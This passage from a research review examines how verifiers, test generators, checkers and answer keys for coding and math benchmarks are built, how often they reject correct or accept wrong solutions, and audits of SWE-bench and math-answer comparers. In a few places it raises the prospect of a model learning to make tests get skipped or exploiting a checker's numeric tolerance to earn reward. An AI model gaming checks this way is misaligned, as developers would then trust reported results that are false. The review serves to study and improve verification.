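Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had the best score of the 36 combinations that Yin and colleagues tested, with a TPR of 75.8% and a TNR of 90.4%. The harness may not fully explain this result, because reasoning settings also differed. In the surviving records, Opus used high reasoning effort in Claude Code, while reasoning was turned off in the Pi records that include a reasoning setting.

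Two Opus verifiers for the same task show how access to the environment can matter. The task was to exchange a pair of earbuds in a customer's order. In Claude Code, the agent carried out the correct exchange itself and recorded the resulting database. Its verifier used that database for comparison and accepted all nine valid cases. In Pi, the agent wrote down the exchange it expected to work but could not run its tests. Its verifier relied on replaying that exchange and rejected all nine valid cases. Both verifiers rejected all eight invalid cases.

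In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) kept the model and settings more constant. They ran GLM-5.2 in seven general-purpose harnesses and in Veritas, a harness they designed for writing verifiers. Three of the researchers also worked on VerifierBench, so this is not an independent replication. The team counted a missing verdict as wrong and measured agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

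On τ²-bench, kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 across the general-purpose harnesses and was 0.79 for Veritas. Veritas also led on three other benchmarks, but its lead over the best alternative was only 0.03 to 0.08. Two runs of the same Claude Code setup on τ²-bench differed by 0.08. The evidence that harnesses differ is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Veritas beats the best alternative.

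For VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues generated each verifier once per combination and did not test the differences for statistical significance, so a gap of a few points between two models could be due to chance variation between runs.

Veritas gives the agent a description of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of rules from fields such as banking, and nine principles for writing verifiers. One is that a correct candidate must pass even if it differs in form from the expected solution. When Zhang and colleagues removed the principles but kept the other additions, kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, far below the 0.56 for the plain harness on which Veritas is built. With more information and no principles, the agent wrote more checks, and its verifiers rejected more correct candidates.

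Even with the principles, false rejections remained common. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, verifiers from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Very few of these failures came from missing verdicts.

### Checkers for security flaws

The agents in VerifierBench had to come up with their own examples of valid and invalid solutions. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one of each. The agents write static-analysis checkers, which are programs that scan source code without running it and report where a particular flaw occurs. Each of the 300 tasks concerns a real security flaw. The agent sees the patch that fixed the flaw and can run its checker on the code before and after the fix.

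To pass, a checker has to compile and report the flaw in the old version but not in the fixed one. It must also raise few false alarms in a wider scan of the project. Claude Opus 5 then judges whether the checker captures the flaw and whether the agent worked properly, for example by following a sound process of analysis and testing. The agent has 50 minutes.

He, Wang and colleagues tested seven models in three harnesses, running each combination three times. On average, 78% of the checkers compiled and 74% distinguished the old version from the fixed one, but only 32% met every requirement. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenCode, reached 45%.

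The drop from 74% to 32% suggests that a checker's success on one known bad example and one known good one is weak evidence of how it will behave on others. But some of the drop comes from requirements on how the agent worked and whether it finished in time. Without those two requirements, the pass rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode rises from 40% to 49%.

An analysis of 4,360 failed runs gives similar results. In 25% of them, the agent ran out of time or another budgeted resource, and in 23%, the judge found its process inadequate. Another 21% failed because the checker did not model the flaw properly. In one case, the agent planned to follow the possible paths through a program, but its checker only matched patterns in the code and ignored locks and control flow. A further 16% failed because of too many false alarms, which are similar to false rejections because the checker objects to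 code that does not have the flaw.

DeepSeek V4 Pro passed far more tasks when it could run its checker during development. When He, Wang and colleagues hid the results of compiling and scanning from the model, its pass rate fell from 40% to 13%. When it had to write the checker in one reply without tools, it passed only one of the 300 tasks, and 237 of its submissions were invalid or incomplete. The researchers ran these tests under somewhat different conditions from the original run, so the lack of feedback and tools may not account for the whole difference.

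## Training pipelines that use model-written checks

Developers already train models on tests that other models helped to write. This practice is most advanced in contest programming, where websites such as Codeforces and AtCoder publish precise problem statements and have judged huge numbers of human solutions. An accepted solution can compute the expected output for any input, so the model writing the tests doesn't have to. Having the model work out expected outputs is a main weakness of test suites written from a description alone.

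The websites' own tests would be the best verifier, but most of them are secret. Sending every candidate program to a website would be far too slow for training, and Codeforces forbids crawlers on its judging pages. Developers therefore build replacement tests.

### Dividing the work

One Codeforces problem gives two whole numbers, n and m, where n is at most m and m is at most 500 million. The solver has to print how many multiplications by 2 or 3 it takes to turn n into m, or −1 if this is impossible. For 120 and 51,840 the answer is 7, because 51,840 is 120 × 2⁴ × 3³. A pipeline typically uses four kinds of program to test solutions to a problem like this:

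| Program | Usual author | What it does | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Model | Produces test inputs | False acceptances, if the inputs miss a type of error |
| Validator | Model | Removes inputs that break the problem's rules | False rejections, if illegal inputs get through |
| Reference solution | Human | Computes the expected outputs | Errors in both directions |
| Checker | Model | Decides whether a candidate's output is acceptable | Errors in both directions |

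The validator matters because a correct program only has to handle legal inputs. If a test sets m to 900 million, above the allowed limit, a correct program may crash or print something unexpected, and the suite will reject it.

The checker for this problem only has to compare two numbers. In another Codeforces problem, the candidate program must print any two different numbers in a given range such that one divides the other. Many pairs are correct, so the checker has to test whether the printed pair meets those conditions.

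### How HardTestGen builds a test suite

He, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline of this kind in *HARDTESTGEN*, along with the dataset it produced, HardTests. They collected 47,136 problems from 13 websites and kept the roughly 32,500 that had at least one human solution and used standard input and output. GPT-4o wrote the generators, validators and checkers, at an average cost of $0.23 per problem.

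The model first writes ten small inputs directly, in the style of the examples in the problem statement. For larger inputs, the model writes a program that returns a random legal input, and the pipeline runs it 20 times.

Random inputs work badly when the outputs fall into categories. In the multiplication problem, almost every random pair gives −1, so a program that always prints −1 would pass. The model therefore replaces the random generator with a separate one for each category, here one for possible pairs and one for impossible pairs.

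Finally, the model describes some flawed solutions, such as slow brute-force programs, and writes generators for inputs that should make them fail. An AtCoder problem shows why this helps. The task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes up, given the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row. One model-written program simulates the walk from every square. It is fast enough to pass on random heights, because each walk ends almost immediately, but when the heights always decrease it needs about 5 billion steps and runs out of time.

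He, Choi and colleagues measured what each type of input adds, using programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. Precision here is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the TPR.

| Inputs in the test suite | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Written out directly | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| Plus random or category generators | 64.7% | 92.0% |
| Plus inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79.2% | 91.7% |

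The extra inputs nearly doubled precision and lowered recall by less than one point. A test suite can therefore become much stricter without rejecting many more correct programs, as long as the expected outputs come from a reliable source.

### Agreement among reference solutions

The pipeline runs up to eight human solutions on every input. If two of them give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, it treats both as reliable and uses their shared outputs as the expected ones. This produced tests for 81.9% of the problems, or about 26,600.

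In 6.6% of the problems, every available human solution was wrong. Some of the human solutions came from older datasets whose tests had let wrong programs through. The agreement rule removed all the outputs in another 5.9% of the problems, and the model produced no legal inputs in 3.7%.

About a quarter of the problems needed a special checker. In one, a program must print the quotient of two numbers to within 0.001. TACO, an earlier dataset that HardTestGen draws on, compares the output with the expected text character by character, so it rejected a correct program that printed ten decimal places. The HardTests checker compares the numerical values and accepts the program.

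The model-written parts can still be wrong. In the multiplication problem, the generator for possible pairs starts from a random n and multiplies up to 20 times. It checks the limit of 500 million only after each multiplication, so it can return an illegal m. The validator should remove these inputs, but the version printed in the paper checks the limit for n but not m. A correct program that relies on the limit could therefore fail.

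### Precision and recall

He, Choi and colleagues compared HardTests with the tests in TACO and CodeContests. A model wrote the inputs in TACO, while CodeContests mostly contains mutated versions of existing inputs. The figures are averages over four difficulty levels.

| Source of the programs | TACO: precision | TACO: recall | CodeContests: precision | CodeContests: recall | HardTests: precision | HardTests: recall |
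|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 79.0% | 51.6% | 86.0% | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% | 78.9% | 61.8% | 89.6% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.4% | 84.7% | 89.0% | 93.2% | 96.5% |
| Human programmers | 81.5% | 80.8% | 77.9% | 86.3% | 79.1% | 93.0% |

HardTests had the highest recall in every row and the highest precision for all three models. For human programs, TACO was slightly more precise.

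Precision depends on the solver as well as the tests, as the formula in the theory section showed. On the hardest problems, HardTests had a precision of 55.9% on the 7B model's programs, compared with 17.8% for TACO. About 44% of the programs HardTests would reward are therefore still wrong.

The figures are a better guide to which test set is more accurate than to how often each one errs, because disputed programs are over-represented in the Codeforces sample. For AtCoder, He, Choi and colleagues could use official tests that had once been public. For Codeforces, they submitted to the website 5% of the models' programs on which the three test sets agreed and 50% of those on which the sets disagreed.

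Using a stronger model to write the checks also helps. On 500 AtCoder problems, precision at the fourth difficulty level was 77% with the open model Qwen3-Coder, 84% with GPT-4o and 93% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Recall stayed between 97% and 99% for all three.

### Choosing and repairing validators and checkers

HardTestGen uses the first validator and checker that the model writes. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has the model write three validators and 40 test inputs, 10 legal and 30 that narrowly break a rule. In one problem, the solver has to place two perpendicular line segments of a given minimum length in a box. In a 4-by-4 box, a length of 5 is legal but 6 is not, because the diagonal is only about 5.66. AutoCode keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly, and chooses among three checkers in the same way.

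This finds programming errors, but the model also labels which of the 40 inputs are legal. If the model misreads a rule, the validator with the same misreading gets the best score.

The selection step made little difference when GPT-5 wrote all the programs. Without it, the false rejection rate rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for validators and 1.4% for checkers. Removing the prompt improvements raised the rate to 2.9%. Zhou and colleagues expect selection to help weaker models more.

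*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks inputs without a validator, by running two human solutions on each input and keeping the input only if the outputs are identical. When too few inputs survive, the model receives the error messages and revises its generator, up to three times. The method produced tests for 27,965 of 28,315 problems. This is a higher share than HardTestGen's, but every problem in this collection already had two solutions that passed the existing tests. Two programs can also agree on an illegal input, and a valid program that handles the input differently would then fail.

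Checkers were harder to get right. Fu, Yang and colleagues had a model write checkers for 700 problems, then had a model review and repair them. They counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 test cases. Review and repair raised the number of valid checkers from 334 to 426, leaving 39% below the standard. The models had the full problem statement, so this is strong evidence that writing a checker for problems with several right answers remains difficult.

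In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the model attacks its own validator and checker. It looks for illegal inputs that the validator accepts and unusual legal inputs that it rejects, and for wrong outputs that the checker passes and unusual correct outputs that it fails. Each successful attack leads to a repair.

An attack can be mistaken, such as when the model treats a wrong output as correct. To reduce this risk, Shi and colleagues restrict these attacks to tiny inputs, have the model write out its reasoning and have a second model check the result. Human experts intervene in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems. For example, if a problem guarantees that a graph has a path through every vertex, a validator has to solve a hard problem to check this.

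Shi and colleagues then add inputs that target specific wrong programs. An agent receives a program that passes the existing tests but was rejected by the official judge, runs it, and tries to find an input that breaks it. The expected output still comes from a human solution. The table shows the effect of each step on 1,000 problems that need a custom checker, from CodeContests+, a newer version of CodeContests.

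| Tests | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 95.3% | 82.2% |
| With the refined validator | 95.5% | 82.1% |
| With the refined checker as well | 96.6% | 84.0% |
| With the targeted inputs as well | 96.4% | 96.1% |

The refined checker improved both rates. The refined validator slightly lowered the TNR, because some illegal inputs had been failing wrong programs by accident.

Most of the improvement came from the targeted inputs, but this result is the least certain. The agent wrote these inputs to catch wrong programs that had passed the original tests, and the TNR appears to have been measured on the same pool of programs. The suite may catch a smaller share of new wrong programs, such as those a model writes during training.

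*AetherCode* (2025) relies much more on people. As a benchmark of 456 problems from leading programming competitions, it has to be accurate but doesn't need to cover tens of thousands of problems. Models write the first set of tests, and people check every validator. Sixty-seven experienced competitors, recruited for the project, then wrote tests to break the wrong solutions that still passed. Reviewers who had each won at least three gold medals in a major university contest audited the results.

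The finished tests have a TPR and a TNR of 100% on more than 30,000 collected human solutions. The experts kept adding tests until every known wrong solution failed, so the perfect TNR on that collection is not an independent measurement. The project acknowledges this limit for problems with fewer than 50 wrong solutions, which is one reason for the final audit.

### Why the published rates are hard to compare

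Zhou and colleagues ran the largest comparison, on 7,538 problems with 26 human submissions each, half of them correct. They used the official verdicts as ground truth. The reasoning model o3 wrote the AutoCode tests.

| Test set | TPR | TNR | Normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% | 92.3% | 46.0 |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 91.4% | 59.8 |
| TACO | 73.1% | 88.5% | 61.6 |
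| HardTests | 74.2% | 87.9% | 62.1 |
| AutoCode | 85.9% | 96.3% | 82.2 |

All five test sets reject correct programs more often than they accept wrong ones, even though human solutions were available. AutoCode still rejects one correct program in seven.

On a second benchmark of 720 recent Codeforces problems, AutoCode did much better, with a TPR of 98.8% and a TNR of 98.7%. But GPT-5 wrote these tests, and language models wrote the solutions, only a quarter of which were correct. Zhou and colleagues could not run the other methods on this benchmark. In their abstract, they nevertheless compare AutoCode's result here, almost 99% agreement with the official verdicts, to about 81% for HardTests on the first benchmark. The comparable figure for AutoCode on the first benchmark is 91.1%.

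Three teams have measured HardTests on human submissions, with very different results:

| Measured by | Problems | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Choi and colleagues | 800 from Codeforces | 93.0% | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,538 | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| Shi and colleagues | 1,000 with a standard comparison of outputs | 98.3% | 79.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 1,000 with a custom checker | 86.6% | 75.4% |

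The teams used different problems and submissions, and they also treated the tests differently. Shi and colleagues first removed every input that their own validator considered illegal, and they used their own checkers for the last row. They found that 2.7% of HardTests inputs were illegal, compared with 18% in TACO and 29% in CodeContests. HardTests averages 39 tests per problem, so it would have about one illegal input per problem if they were evenly spread, and a single one can make a suite reject a correct program. This may partly explain the low TPR that Zhou and colleagues found, since they name illegal inputs as a common cause of false rejections.

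The rates for Klear-CodeTest, a TPR of 91.4% and a TNR of 87.8%, do not belong in either table. Fu, Yang and colleagues had no official verdicts for their model-written solutions, so they counted a solution as correct if it passed the public tests, the CodeContests tests and their own tests. By that definition, every correct solution passes their tests, and the TPR should be 100%. The reported figure must come from some other calculation or from unstable test runs, and in either case it does not measure how often the tests reject correct programs.

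### Finding inputs without this support

Pipelines combine many generators with repeated filtering, so their results don't show how well a model chooses test inputs by itself. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of 500 Codeforces problems and 100,000 wrong human submissions. The models supply only inputs, and the benchmark leaves out problems with several right answers, so it doesn't measure false rejections.

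In one task, a model writes a set of inputs for a problem without seeing the wrong programs. With 20 inputs, Qwen3-32B, the best of the 19 models, exposed 95.7% of the wrong programs, close to the human experts' 97.2%. In the other task, the model sees one wrong program and has to find a single input that makes it fail. Qwen3-32B succeeded 43.8% of the time and the experts 93.3%.

Reading the program clearly helped the experts, since a single input they wrote without seeing one exposed only 56.2% of the wrong programs. Qwen3-32B exposed 50.8% without seeing the program, more than it did when it could see it. The two tasks use different samples of programs, so seeing the code may not have made the model worse, but there is no sign that it helped much. The human figures come from only two experts and 20 problems.

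Slow programs were particularly hard to expose. Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that exceeded the time limit. One likely reason is that a slow program often fails only on a very large input, which a model can produce with a generator but cannot easily write out in full.

Newer models do better with more support. In the CodeHacker experiments, DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the wrong programs when it could reason, run code and revise its attempts, and 23.8% with reasoning turned off. Qwen3-32B broke 23.6% with reasoning. The wrong programs had already passed a full test suite and were probably harder to break than those in TestCase-Eval, so Qwen3-32B's lower figure here doesn't mean the extra support made it worse.

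### When a model supplies the solution too

All of these pipelines need a human solution, so they can't be used on new problems or on most tasks outside programming contests. He, Choi and colleagues tested two ways of working without one on 165 AtCoder problems, with 50 sample programs per problem.

In the method from AceCoder, an earlier system, a model writes 20 inputs and their expected outputs. Another model then writes a solution, and the method deletes every test that this solution fails. In the alternative method, a model writes a simple brute-force solution, which computes the outputs for ten small inputs. An eleventh input is as large as the rules allow, and a program passes that test if it finishes in time, whatever it prints.

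| Method | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written outputs, filtered by a model's solution | 97.4% | 67.5% |
| Outputs from a model's brute-force solution | 97.8% | 82.3% |

Both TPRs are far above those of the unfiltered suites for HumanEval+, although the problems and models differ. In exchange, the first method accepts about a third of wrong programs. When a solution fails a test, the filter deletes the test even if the solution is wrong, so it can remove the tests that would catch a common mistake. It also tends to keep easy tests, because a model is more likely to get the output wrong for a long input. In one problem about choosing dishes from two lists, the rules allow 100,000 dishes per list but no remaining test had more than five, so a program that was far too slow passed.

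The brute-force method uses slow, exhaustive programs because they are often easier to write correctly than fast ones. For one problem that the model could not solve directly, its brute-force program gave the right output for every test.

In AutoCode, Zhou and colleagues have the model write the problem as well. The model modifies an existing Codeforces problem, then writes a fast solution and a brute-force one. AutoCode keeps the problem only if the two solutions agree on every test, apart from tests on which the brute-force program runs out of time. This filter removed 27% of the problems. Human experts judged the fast solution correct for 86% of the problems before filtering and 94% after.

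These percentages imply that the filter is fairly imprecise. Of every 100 problems, about 14 began with a wrong fast solution. The filter removed roughly 10 of those, but it also removed about 17 of the 86 problems whose fast solution was correct. Of the 73 that remained, about 4 still had a wrong solution, even though the model's two programs had agreed on every test that both completed.

Agreement can fail in this way when both programs contain the same mistake. Suppose a model writes the two-index task from the first section, but neither of its programs requires the indices to be distinct. Both may return (1,1) for the list [1,2,3,4] and a target of 4. The filter finds no disagreement, and the tests then reject solutions that follow the written instructions. Weak tests could also explain some of the remaining errors, because two different programs may agree on every test by chance.

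The filter may have discarded some of the most useful problems, since problems just beyond a model's ability are good candidates for training. About 4.2% of the generated problems were solvable, but not by the model itself. The filter tends to remove these because it requires the model's own fast solution to be right, and Zhou and colleagues have no automatic way to recover them. They also did not train a model on the generated problems, so the experiment measures the problems' quality but not their effect on training.

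The agent environments in DeepSeek-V3.2 and *Agent-World*, described in the first section, also rely on agreement, so a misreading that recurs across programs or attempts can pass their filters. Contest pipelines have a better safeguard because they can use official verdicts on human solutions, which do not depend on how the model reads the problem.

### What a training gain shows

Developers often argue that a set of verifiers is good by showing that training on it improved a model. Two of the contest pipelines can be used to test this argument directly, because both teams trained Qwen3-4B once on their own tests and once on tests from TACO. The table gives the share of problems the model solved in one attempt on LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark.

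| Training | He, Choi and colleagues | Fu, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 54.1% |
| TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.3% |
| The team's own tests | 39.4% | 59.1% |

In both experiments the team's own tests gave the better result, which fits the view that better tests help. But a gain doesn't prove that the verifiers were correct. The TACO tests appear harmful in the first column and useful in the second, even though they rejected 27% of correct human submissions in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

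The two experiments differ in programming language, training algorithm and choice of problems, any of which could explain why their results conflict. He, Choi and colleagues also evaluated on only 105 problems, so their gain of 0.9 points is about one problem. Their result is clearer when the model has ten attempts at each problem. It solved 68 problems at least once after training on HardTests, compared with 60 after training on TACO and 59 before training.

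Training can improve a model even when the checks make many errors, because valid solutions only have to earn more reward on average than invalid ones. At the error rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for TACO, a correct program would earn 0.62 more on average than a wrong one. Some errors also do little visible damage. For example, a test suite that rejects every solution to one problem does not stop the model from improving on the others.

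Developers may remove such problems before training starts. Fu, Yang and colleagues dropped every question that the untrained model never passed. This saves computation, but it removes questions that are too hard along with questions whose test suites reject everything, so the later gain doesn't show how many suites were broken.

A poor training result is equally weak evidence that the tests were wrong. He, Choi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate its own solutions, choosing for each problem one that HardTests had accepted, one that it had rejected, or one at random. All three versions solved fewer problems in one attempt than the original model:

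| Solutions used for training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Accepted by HardTests | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Chosen at random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Rejected by HardTests | 34.0% | 54.9% |

With ten attempts, the models' ranking matches the expected quality of their training data. With one attempt, the model trained on rejected solutions did better than the one trained on a random mixture. That would be hard to explain by the accuracy of HardTests alone. Training on its own solutions may have harmed the model in ways unrelated to the tests, or the difference may be noise. Someone who saw only the one-attempt scores could conclude that the tests were useless, although direct measurements show that they identify most correct programs.

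## Audits of verifiers in use

Training results are a poor guide to whether a verifier is correct, so checking one requires examining the verifier itself. Several teams have audited the verifiers in widely used benchmarks, where people wrote or approved most of the tests. These audits give some idea of how often people get verifiers wrong, which the experiments with models do not measure.

### SWE-bench Verified

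Every SWE-bench task comes from a GitHub issue that developers have already fixed. A model sees the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and the verifier runs the tests the developers submitted with their fix. The developers wrote those tests to check their own change, not to accept every valid fix.

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks, with three people reviewing each task. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), the developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept 500 tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that this selection favours clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions, so Verified should have fewer unfair tests than ordinary software projects.

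OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the task description does not mention. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

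One of the 138 tasks is to make a diagram tool read Python type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers created for their own fix and the task description never mentions. A valid solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs. Another task comes from a change that fixed three problems in one mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

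The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because a model often failed them. A test that rejects valid solutions makes a task hard to pass, so this choice also selected for faulty tests. The 82 flawed tasks would be 16.4% of the benchmark if the other 362 were all sound, but OpenAI did not review those.

Some of the 362 probably have faulty tests too, because a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software.

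Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the rate for all 500 tasks. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and counted a task as overspecified if both models answered that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. By this criterion, 117 tasks (23%) were overspecified. The rate depended strongly on which tasks were included. It was 85% among tasks that none of the top 30 published agents had solved and 5% among tasks that at least 90% of those agents had solved.

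The two models also judged tasks with known answers. They flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. If those rates held for the whole benchmark, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel, and the true share of overspecified tasks would also be about 23%. However, the tasks with known answers were clear cases, so the models may be less accurate on borderline ones.

As a further check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix, and 61% passed. Some of those may still be wrong, since loosening the tests of unflagged tasks also allowed 29% of failed patches to pass. The check is also not fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two judges.

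All of these tasks had passed human review. The reviewers could read every test, but to notice that one was too strict, they had to think of a valid fix that would fail it. For example, in one Django task, a date field must not crash when a user submits an extremely large year. The test requires the field to return exactly the string "0-0-0". A valid fix could instead return the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but a reviewer who doesn't think of that fix may find the test reasonable.

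### SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and several models' attempts for each of the 731 tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. Two groups then reviewed those 286. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of all 731 tasks. Software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of all tasks.

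These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, but they count all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so they would be higher if they included any faults the filter missed. The reviewers may also have been too ready to call a task broken. They saw only flagged tasks, so the audit provides no measure of how often they would call a sound task broken.

"Broken" also covers tasks whose tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass, and tasks whose instructions point the solver towards the wrong behaviour. Weak tests were the engineers' most common complaint on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' on 4.1%. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the public tasks for overspecified tests alone, but they had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so their false-alarm rate on Pro is unknown.

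Other benchmarks appear to have far fewer defects. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applied the same model-based audit to three sets of tasks and kept 63% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 93% in SWE-bench Multilingual and 97% in DeepSWE. The error rate of tests therefore differs between established benchmarks.

### Wrong solutions that pass

The 2024 screening looked for tests that reject valid solutions, but SWE-bench tests also accept wrong ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to add tests to SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

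Some of the added tests were unfair. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to details of the reference patch. The team revised or removed those tests. Any unfair tests it missed would make the 19.78% figure too high.

Estimates of the share of tasks that accept a wrong patch vary widely. *RoboBugBench* cites 77% for Verified, while Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, cites 28.5% from another study. Part of the difference may come from how hard each team searched for wrong patches that pass, since one is enough to count a task.

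### Defects found while building VerifierBench

When Yin and colleagues built VerifierBench, their audit of the source benchmarks led them to exclude 45 of 267 tasks:

| Source benchmark | Tasks excluded | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 35 | The program that reads the test results counts skipped tests as passes |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | A browser that fails to start counts as a successful check |
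| Terminal-Bench | 1 | Repeated runs on the same solution give opposite verdicts |
| BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls | 5 | The answer key contradicts the task's rules on leaving out arguments that have default values |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | The program misreads a symbol in the test output and gives full credit when it finds no tests to count |

The browser defect affects a task about removing JavaScript from a web page. The verifier opens the page and checks whether a script triggers an alert. If the browser never starts, no alert appears, so the page passes. In the three SWE-bench tasks, a patch that changes nothing can pass.

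These exclusions removed all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks from the collection, but 35 of them share one mistake in one program. The share of faulty tasks is therefore a poor measure of how often the people who wrote the individual tests made mistakes. Outside Terminal-Bench, the audit excluded only 8 of 230 tasks. A shared mistake could still do a lot of damage in training, because a model that learned to cause tests to be skipped would earn rewards on every affected task.

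Yin and colleagues excluded no SWE-bench tasks for overspecified tests. If the 23% estimate held for the 50 SWE-bench tasks they started with, about 11 should have had one. The sample may have been better than average, but the method probably also missed some. It finds an overspecified test only if one of the valid solutions written for the audit fails it, and the retained code tasks have only about three alternative solutions each.

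### Programs that compare mathematical answers

Xin found a way to prove, without asking anyone to judge the answers, that a program for comparing mathematical answers rejects correct ones. The method is to rewrite the stored answer without changing its mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop after a fraction, and submit the result to the program. The rewritten answer is as correct as the original, so any rejection is an error.

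Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. About 114,000 of these count towards the acceptance rates below. The rest come from deliberately wrong answers, from formats outside a verifier's stated scope, or from formats whose status depends on the verifier's rules. The stored answers include 2,000 synthetic ones, so the last column gives the rates without them.

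| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | Without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Exact, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Gupta and Joshi cite the range from 53.8% to 95.2% in their survey, but most of the spread comes from one configuration, the plain-expression setting. Without it, the rates differ by about 15 points, and by only about 4 points when the synthetic answers are also removed. Each verifier's rate covers only the formats that Xin judged it to support, so the sets of answers differ, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. However, when Xin ran the two Math-Verify settings on the same set of answers, they gave different results for half of them.

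For Math-Verify's default setting, 93% of false rejections involved spaces, line breaks or punctuation. Xin concludes that the main problem is tidying up text, not understanding mathematical notation. But the 93% partly reflects the choice of tests, because about half of the rewritten answers for this setting had such changes. The verifier rejected 37.2% of those answers and 37.5% of the rewritten answers in set notation, which were much rarer in the test.

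The second verifier in the table accepted every equivalent answer on which it reached a verdict. It returned no verdict on the other 12.7%, usually because it could not parse the answer.

The same verifier was the only one of the four to accept answers that were off by one. It allows a relative error of 1 in 10,000, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and rejected every one when the correct answer was smaller. The overall false acceptance rate of 16% does not show this pattern, which a model could learn to exploit on problems with large answers.

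Xin did not measure how often models write answers in these forms. The errors may be rare for a model that always uses the expected format and common for other models. Xin also assumed that the stored answers were correct, so the audit did not measure mistakes in the answer keys.

### Answer keys in a production system

Chen and colleagues audited answer keys that models had written for a working product. Their system used ten language models to generate school assessment questions for 755 curriculum standards. The corpus contains 43,227 scored items. Each fill-in-the-blank question needed a key that listed every acceptable answer. After a model drafted a key, an adversarial self-review checked it for mistakes. A commercial model judge then graded the finished items.

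The judge marked 2,586 fill-in items as failures. It attributed 316 to answers missing from the key, 33 to wrong entries in the key, and the rest, about 87%, to other problems. Over successive rounds of self-review, wrong entries became less common and missing answers more common. Deleting wrong entries can't create omissions, so if the counts are right, the review was probably deleting valid answers too.

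The ratio is weak evidence because the judge was unreliable. When it graded the same items again, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts on fill-in questions. Those verdicts were still somewhat informative, since only 4.4% of the fill-in items that passed the first time failed the second time. But most of the reported errors might not reappear in another run.

The judge may also have reported omissions that did not exist. In the experiment with planted errors, GPT-5.1 often proposed extra words for synonym keys that already matched the reference. A judge that did the same would inflate the number of omissions. Chen and colleagues suggest having people recheck 50 to 100 of the failures without seeing the judge's labels, but they have not reported such a check. They treat the corpus only as evidence of the direction of the errors.

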